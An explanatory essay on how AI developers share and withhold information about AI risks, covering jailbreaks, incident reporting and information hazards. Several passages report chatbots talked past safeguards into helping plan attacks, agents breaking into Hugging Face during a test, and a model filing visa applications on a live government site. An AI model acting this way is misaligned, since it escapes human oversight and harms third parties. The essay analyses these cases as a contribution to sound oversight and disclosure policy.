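# Sharing information about AI risks: what to tell governments, civil society and rival developers, and what is dangerous to publish

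## What is shared about AI risks, and with whom?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, find inputs that defeat their safeguards, customers who try to misuse their products, abilities nobody planned for, and accidents in their own test environments. Sharing information about AI risks means passing such findings on to those who can act on them: other developers, governments, researchers, civil society organisations and the general public. Most of this sharing is voluntary, though laws require some of it. Some of this information would also help an attacker, a competitor or a hostile state.

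Suppose a developer tests a new model before release with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a filter on inputs and outputs. The testers find that the model can guide a person with modest training through one difficult step towards a biological weapon. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, checks that both work, and releases the model. The model now has a blocked misuse capability, meaning that it could help with something harmful and only its safeguards prevent it. What should the developer say about this, and to whom?

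The public has an interest in knowing that a product's safety depends on a filter. Outside researchers could check whether the test was sound. A government could ask whether other models have the same ability, including those that anyone can download and run without a filter. Rival developers could look for it in their own systems, which may not block it. But a would-be attacker learns what to ask about even from the bare statement that a model can help with this step, and a detailed account of the test would be easier for attackers to copy as well as for researchers to check.

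### What there is to share

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists three kinds of information that members exchange: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Developers also hold test results, records of incidents, and safety methods.

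Vulnerabilities are mostly flaws in safeguards. The most familiar is the jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards would normally block. The Forum also counts data poisoning as a vulnerability, which means planting corrupt examples in a model's training data. A developer can use a report of a jailbreak to fix the flaw, and its rivals can test whether the same input works on their own models. But anyone who wants the blocked help can also use that input, unchanged, until the developer fixes the flaw.

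Threat intelligence is information about the people who attack or misuse models, including who they are, which accounts they use and how they work. OpenAI publishes some of what it finds. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists eight such reports between February 2024 and October 2025, on subjects including state-affiliated hackers and covert influence operations. Security teams elsewhere can use the reports to look for the same patterns, but the groups being watched can also read them and learn that they need new methods.

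Some threat intelligence also protects sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information through the Forum about users who extract answers from American models to train cheaper imitations, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies warn that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. US officials reportedly estimate that copying also costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this exchange serves safety.

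The opening case falls under "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy. Health and security officials who know of such an ability can prepare for the attacks it makes easier. But from the same information, a person planning an attack learns that a model is worth trying, and a hostile state learns what is possible.

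Test results are the evidence for claims that a model is dangerous or safe. For misuse, the main measure of interest is uplift, or how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each refused some requests at first, but within twelve hours of testing each had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack with an explosive device or on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

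The GAO published this finding in November. It withheld the prompts, the methods of getting past the safeguards, and which platform had produced which plan, because it feared that others would reproduce the experiments, according to *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Legislators could act on the general result, and one senator announced hearings, but outside readers have less information for assessing it. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and the GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but lay outside its scope. *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the agency as writing that the models had produced in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. Without a comparison group, the agency's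 estimate of the time saved is a judgement, and the test is better evidence that the safeguards of the time could fail than that the chatbots provided uplift.

An incident usually means an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its controls, and a near miss means one that could have caused harm but did not. In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Security Agency, and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined these terms more precisely, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In a "super intelligence control incident", an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits or human oversight that its operator had put in place. The event counts even if it affects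 nobody outside the company, but not if an adversary's instructions were the primary cause, which excludes successful jailbreaks. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

Other developers can use a report of this sort to look for the same weakness in their own controls, and an attacker can use it to learn which controls tend to fail. Hoefer adds that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. That may be acceptable, since liability is one way to penalize a company for carelessness, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep detail out of reports.

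Safety methods are techniques for protection, such as how to train a model to refuse requests, how to build a filter, and which questions to test a model with. A smaller developer could adopt published methods at little cost, but publishing them can also help attackers, even though they seem the safest kind of information to release. An attacker who reads a filter's test questions learns what its builders thought of and can ask something else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both ask. The Forum plans to share some of its tools and resources only privately because of their information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information.

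### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and the Forum wrote its May brief largely to distinguish between them. The table gives the Forum's distinctions and adds coordinated disclosure, a practice from cybersecurity that the brief does not define.

| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
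|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuous, usually before anything has gone wrong | Among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, each giving and receiving | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and repairing the cause |
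| Coordinated disclosure | From the discovery of a flaw to an agreed date of publication | From the finder to those who can fix the flaw, then to everyone | Repair before attackers learn of the flaw |

In the case of the biological step, the developer shares information if it voluntarily briefs other companies or a government agency, and it may hear in return what they have found. Incident reporting would apply if somebody got past the filter and the event met a legal definition; the company would then have to formally notify an authority. Its response would already be under way, with staff closing the account, repairing the filter and preserving the records. Coordinated disclosure would apply if an outside researcher discovered the jailbreak, told the developer privately, and delayed publication until an agreed day. The Frontier Model Forum did something similar when it helped notify researchers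 at other firms after Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw can be fixed. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that it suits AI agents. When a model finds and uses access that it should not have, "there's no patch to issue", he told Infosecurity Magazine for *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. A similar problem arises when a company blocks a capability with a filter, because the filter fixes only that company's product and every other model with the capability still has it.

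Reporting rules also fit the opening case poorly, because they apply after an incident and none has occurred. A September 2026 Reuters article, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no broad duty in American law to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet done concrete harm. According to the article, California does require large developers to publish how they assess certain risks, including bioweapons. Beyond that, an American developer in the opening case decides for itself much of what others will learn.

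Proposals differ on whether the law should require companies to report near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. It argues that if companies had to report every anomaly, the volume of reports would hide the serious ones, and that companies would reveal less to one another if they feared a penalty for what they shared. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

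The Frontier Model Forum's worry about volume is reasonable, but its members are the companies that would have to report incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop that same May, the Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Voluntary channels therefore revealed these incidents, but nobody knows how many others they missed. Kara's brief also addresses part of the Forum's concern by proposing trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

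### From the 2023 commitments to the incidents of 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI reprinted them in *Moving AI governance forward*. In the commitment on information sharing, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The firmest part was a promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The commitment says such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information, but does not require companies to share any particular finding through it. The companies also said they would engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate".

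The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes. They agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including their tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The commitments do not specify who decides what is responsible, or by what standard. A developer that had blocked a biological capability in its model could arguably have kept the reporting commitment by stating that it had tested for biological risks and leaving out the results.

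Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's summary of that round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), commits the signatories to sharing information on managing AI risks across the industry and with governments, civil society and academia, without the earlier qualifiers "work toward" and "as appropriate". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

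Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, the same month as the first commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its tasks was to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information. In their announcement, the founders promised to follow the practice of responsible disclosure used in fields such as cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2023).

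*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Every company belonged to some forum for information sharing, which was the only part of the commitment on sharing that outsiders could confirm for all sixteen. Nine showed evidence of sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing it with the government, based on agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The researchers acknowledge that the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, so a company that scored zero may have shared information privately.

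The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and reported a year later that they were doing so. By then the arrangements mainly covered what attackers might do to a model or with it. But disclosure became a political issue in 2026 because models themselves had acted outside their limits. Congress began to debate stronger controls after OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face. In October Anthropic revealed, among other episodes, that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website.

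The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must report such incidents immediately. Its statement called notification "not optional" but named no penalty for delay, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Representatives of 21 countries, soon joined by nine more, called for a shared international channel for reporting serious safety incidents. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot that would include near misses, as aviation reporting does. The leaders of the United States and China had not signed the countries' call, The Independent Singapore noted in *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

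## How can a true report of a risk cause harm?

An accurate report of a risk can help someone do harm, even if its author meant to prevent it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can cause harm. He did not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so a report can fit one of his categories and still be worth publishing.

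### Bostrom's categories

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by how the information travels, and a 2022 experiment illustrates three of his categories. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, used an AI model called MegaSyn to generate candidate drugs. A Swiss government institute for protection against chemical and other weapons hired the company to find out whether such models could be misused. A scientist rewarded the model for finding toxic compounds instead of safe ones, and within hours it had generated thousands of toxic compounds. Peter Bergen recounts the experiment in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

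The list of compounds is a data hazard because someone could use its specific details directly. The general method is an idea hazard because a chemist who never saw the list could learn from one sentence that a drug-discovery model can also look for poisons, and could work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

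An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens the search. News coverage of the MegaSyn experiment could do this for people who would never have read a chemistry journal. But the danger in this case is easy to overstate, because many of the compounds may be impossible to make or too unstable to use, as Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out in the same journal.

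A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a bad role model or a way of organising a firm. A detailed account of how a criminal group divided its work between people and chatbots could help other groups copy the arrangement, even if it contained no prompts. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is that able researchers may avoid an important subject because it also attracts cranks. A developer that reports a dangerous capability reveals that it has a model worth stealing, and customers may conclude that its product is less safe than those of competitors who kept quiet.

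The developer that blocked its model's help with a step towards a biological weapon could publish one sentence saying so, without naming the step or including any prompt or test question. That sentence would contain no data hazard and no procedure to imitate. But it would still create an attention hazard, because attackers would learn that the model is worth trying to jailbreak and that a similar model without a filter might help them. It would also create the signalling hazards just described.

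Whether the sentence creates an idea hazard depends on what attackers already know. Bergen reports that in June 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned publicly that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures. A month later the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models on weapons of mass destruction, in which 15 supplied information beyond what was publicly available. After such warnings, an attacker would probably learn little from another general statement, but one that named the step would narrow the search much further.

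Bostrom nevertheless warns against assuming that public information is harmless to repeat, since repetition makes an idea more prominent. Journalists may also spell out what a report leaves unsaid. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a case in which scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their methods. Journalists then explained the implications to a much larger audience.

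### What al-Qaeda's memo can prove

The standard historical example of an attention hazard is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", through frequent warnings that anyone could make them simply from materials that were easy to get. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), citing a *New Yorker* article, treats American concern about bioterrorism as what prompted al-Qaeda to begin its biological programme.

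The text of the message comes from Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they had been looted from Atif's office. Cullison quoted the message in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces a long passage. The computers' link to Atif rests on the seller's word, but other evidence supports the claim that the programme existed. Investigators found letters near Kandahar that a Pakistani microbiologist had written to al-Zawahiri while trying to obtain anthrax for him.

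So the message is good evidence of how al-Zawahiri explained his interest to a colleague, but much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have had no such programme without the warnings. Al-Zawahiri was trying to win support for a project, and mentioning the enemy's fear of these weapons would help him do that, whatever had first interested him in them. Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on them to a longstanding ambition. According to the Long War Journal (2005), the weapons maker Abu Khabab had been working independently before the formal programme began. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Together, this evidence suggests that public warnings helped to steer an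 existing ambition towards biological weapons.

Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, thought al-Zawahiri had in mind a warning from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. The link is plausible, but it also suited Leitenberg's wider argument that people had deliberately exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) summarises that argument with approval.

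The example also doesn't fully fit Bostrom's definition, because the warnings were partly false. They led al-Zawahiri to believe that biological weapons were simple to make, and the programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccines to protect staff, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor abandoned the laboratory when American-led forces invaded in October 2001. A warning that explained how hard these weapons are to produce might have attracted less interest.

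Even taken at face value, the memo shows only that a warning without technical detail can attract a dangerous reader. It can't show how often this happens, since groups that ignored the same warnings had no reason to write memos about them. Lewis and colleagues offer a second case. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that those powers considered the weapons useful, and developed its own.

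### What the reader already has

How dangerous a finding is depends on what its readers can do with it. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. A published jailbreak resembles the banking flaw, since anyone can copy it. Knowledge about one step towards a biological weapon is useless to most people, although applying it takes less and less skill.

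A reader's skill also determines what that reader could have found out alone. If the likely attackers are few and highly capable, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they already know it or soon will. A hostile intelligence service, for example, can test AI models for itself and would gain little from a developer's one-sentence statement. But the same statement might show a lone amateur where to start. When there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can help them, because most would never have made it themselves.

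Lewis and colleagues consider a finding highly hazardous only if it gives someone significantly more capacity to do harm than widely available information does. Measuring an AI model's uplift requires the same comparison, which the Government Accountability Office did not make when it tested chatbots.

Most weapons also require several pieces of knowledge, and one piece is less hazardous when many others are missing. The most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, which may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire in the lab and seldom write down. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve gas attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain in a liquid that was too thick and contained too few spores, according to the Combating Terrorism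 Center.

The cult already knew that anthrax was dangerous, but somebody who could diagnose its mistakes might have helped it greatly. A developer can therefore safely admit that its model recites textbook facts about pathogens. If it announces that the model can correct a novice's laboratory errors, however, it tells attackers where to find the kind of help that the cult lacked.

This assessment can go out of date. The published genome of a dangerous virus became more hazardous as DNA synthesis machines improved, and a remark about an AI capability may become more hazardous once people can download models that have it. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when it is unclear how hazardous information is, because underestimating the hazard is usually worse than overestimating it. They add that information which resolves the uncertainty is very valuable, so the same reasoning can justify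 withholding a dangerous result and publishing a test of how dangerous it is.

The scale of the possible harm also matters. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The worst case was that someone would alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the human vaccine. Lewis and colleagues think that disclosing a threat of that size requires a stronger justification, even if few people could carry it out.

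### When several people hold the same finding

Suppose five laboratories hold the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each wants the best outcome for everyone and decides independently, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten laboratories it would be about 65%, and with twenty, about 88%.

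*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. If each of N agents has a probability p of mistakenly acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The value of p depends on how harmful the action is. In the paper's model, each agent estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is then about 50%.

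The group in this model errs even though nobody in it is selfish or biased, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism may be a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy from public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake.

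The 41% figure assumes that the five laboratories err independently. If they consult the same advisers and rely on the same tests, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure will fall towards 10%. But even partly independent judgements make the group more likely to publish than any one member.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this position should lower their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. Each of the five laboratories would have to cut its chance of error from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's chance down to 10%.

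The simplest way to follow the principle is for the agents who hold the information to share their data and reasoning and try to agree. This fails if they can't identify one another, or if telling one another is itself hazardous. A second method requires no communication. An agent's decision to publish matters only if everyone else has decided against it, so the agent should ask how far to trust its own estimate in that case, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a single agent should act if its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. Under a third approach, moral deference, an agent goes along with the group even if it still disagrees.

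But requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite danger. Suppose instead that publication would do more good than harm, but each of the five laboratories can veto it and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one vetoes the report is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote does better in both cases, because at least three of the five laboratories would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%.

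In the case of the biological step, only the developer knows the test results at first. This prevents anyone else from publishing them by mistake, but it also means no one can overrule the developer if it wrongly stays silent. As rivals find the same ability in their own models, the finding becomes less likely to be suppressed and more likely to be published rashly.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

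Publication can also do harm without helping any particular attacker. Bostrom uses the term development hazard for progress in a field that gives people new powers with bad consequences. His main example is the physics that led to nuclear weapons. Some AI safety researchers worry that their own work carries a similar risk. A researcher trying to make a model more predictable may discover why it reasons badly, and publishing that finding may show others how to build a more capable one. Powerful systems could then arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

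The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of controlling very capable AI, acted on this worry. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. Soares feared some results would help others build advanced AI. He also believed his researchers would think more freely if they didn't first have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

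In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its unpublished research and began looking for other approaches. By January 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities. The research might have failed even if MIRI had published it, so the results don't show that withholding it was wrong. But outsiders could neither build on the work nor find its errors, and they still can't judge whether withholding it kept anything dangerous from spreading.

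This argument for secrecy is weak when a report describes a capability that could be misused but has been blocked. Rivals would learn from the report that a model can help with a biological step, but not how to train a better model.

### The case against secrecy

In 2013 researchers described what they believed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. For that reason, and with the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the claims about both its sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues think the case suggests that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

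A developer could be wrong in the same way about having found a dangerous capability, or about having blocked it, and outsiders can't find the mistake without access to the evidence. In the toxin case, though, a small number of competent laboratories with samples were enough to correct the mistake, so it doesn't show that everybody needed the sequence. The case is a strong argument for letting independent experts check a secret result, but a weaker one for publishing it in full.

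Secrecy can also leave defenders unprepared. Some experts thought the mousepox paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, which prompted work on drugs. The Australian government allowed publication mainly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Similarly, an AI company may release a model without a filter it needs because the company doesn't know that the model has a capability a rival has blocked in its own.

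A true report can also damage a reputation. Bostrom includes embarrassment among his hazards and notes that it can cost a firm billions of dollars. A company therefore has a motive to hide a failed safeguard whether or not the details would help an attacker, and it can cite security in either case. Only someone who has seen the withheld material can tell whether security was the real reason. But forced openness can do harm too. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meetings had discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their internal discussions may likewise stop writing down their doubts.

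Secrecy can also backfire if it comes too late. In 2011 two teams of virologists submitted papers on altered forms of bird flu that might spread between people, and one team had already presented its work at a conference. A US advisory board then recommended against publishing the papers, and the dispute drew in several governments and the World Health Organization. A public dispute like this shows attackers which work experts consider dangerous, and Bostrom observes that people who notice an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider the hazard before they start an experiment, when few people know about it and a decision to stay quiet attracts no attention.

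## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

A report that helps an attacker may also help someone prepare a defence, so the case for publishing depends partly on which side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a framework for comparing the two effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They considered only deliberate misuse, not the other benefits of openness such as scientific progress, so publishing could be worthwhile overall even if it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

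### What decides the balance

Like Lewis and colleagues, Shevlane and Dafoe think that publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. But they reject the argument that publishing does no harm because another research group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could reason that way, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

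Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts depending on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups, who can write the code themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

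Defenders gain little from a report if they already knew about the danger, or if they can't do much about it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and each building would have had to change its own locks. Defenders gain even less from the design of a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one. Software is usually easier to repair, because its maker can often correct the code within weeks and send the fix to users automatically.

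The table applies these questions to an ordinary software flaw and to the case of the developer that has stopped its model from helping with a step towards a biological weapon.

| Question | Software flaw | Blocked biological capability |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because software has a constant supply of flaws | Skilled groups could test models themselves, but a novice might not know where to look |
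| Could they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes working attack code | Only with materials and laboratory skill, though a model may supply some of the skill |
| Can defenders respond? | Usually, with a patch | Developers can add filters and health officials can prepare, but some viruses have no vaccine |
| What does it cost to spread the fix? | Little, if updates are automatic | Little for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

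Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

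Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that such a delay would allow a repair, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Tools that detect AI-generated material help only partly. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

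Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argued for this without measuring it, and mainly considered research that helps people build AI systems. A company's report of a jailbreak is more like a report of a software flaw, since the company can change a model on its own servers for every user at once. The fix is less dependable than a software patch, though, because a filter that stops one jailbreak may let a reworded version through.

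### The evidence from software

People often argue that publishing software flaws forces makers to fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But publication also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before the patch is ready.

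Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, set up to record intruders. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws published without a patch attracted 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than flaws that stayed secret. Nearly all of this increase came from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

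The estimates also changed with the method. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day. The simple comparison suggested that patching a known flaw cut attacks by 0.48 a day, but in the regression patched flaws attracted 0.17 more attacks than published flaws without a patch. When the researchers also accounted for how long each flaw and patch had been public, patching appeared to reduce attacks again. The study is reasonable evidence that publication attracts attacks, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

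It also suggests that a patch can reveal a flaw, because attackers can examine it to see what the maker changed. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after publication if there was no patch. An AI company that announces a new filter may likewise show attackers what its model could do without one.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) analysed far more data: 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. It compared full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with coordinated (or "limited") disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure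 on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total under immediate disclosure.

In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers argue that attackers gave up earlier because full disclosure also led firms to protect themselves sooner. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, but they warn that weaker and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm even if the total is unchanged. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

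None of these researchers could randomly choose which flaws became public. They can observe how attacks changed after publication, but to estimate what would have happened if the finder had kept quiet, they have to assume that the flaws they compare are otherwise alike. The flaws may differ, because a finder may publish at once when the maker has ignored a warning or attacks have already begun, and such flaws might attract more attacks under any policy. Researchers also can't count every attack. Honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and systems that recognise attacks by known patterns may miss those on flaws nobody has described.

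Secrecy does not always protect people. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Earlier disclosure would have helped the first victims, but disclosure also drew in many more attackers, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

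Even working attack code can help defenders. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that turns such code into rules for detecting the attack. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, attack code was public a median of 22 days before the first detection rule. During that time, defenders could have used the code to write a rule, but attackers could have used it unchanged. Withholding code can also hinder defenders in AI. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) classes 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on language-model security as functionally closed-source. Defenders who want to test their systems against the attacks in those papers must first rebuild the attacks.

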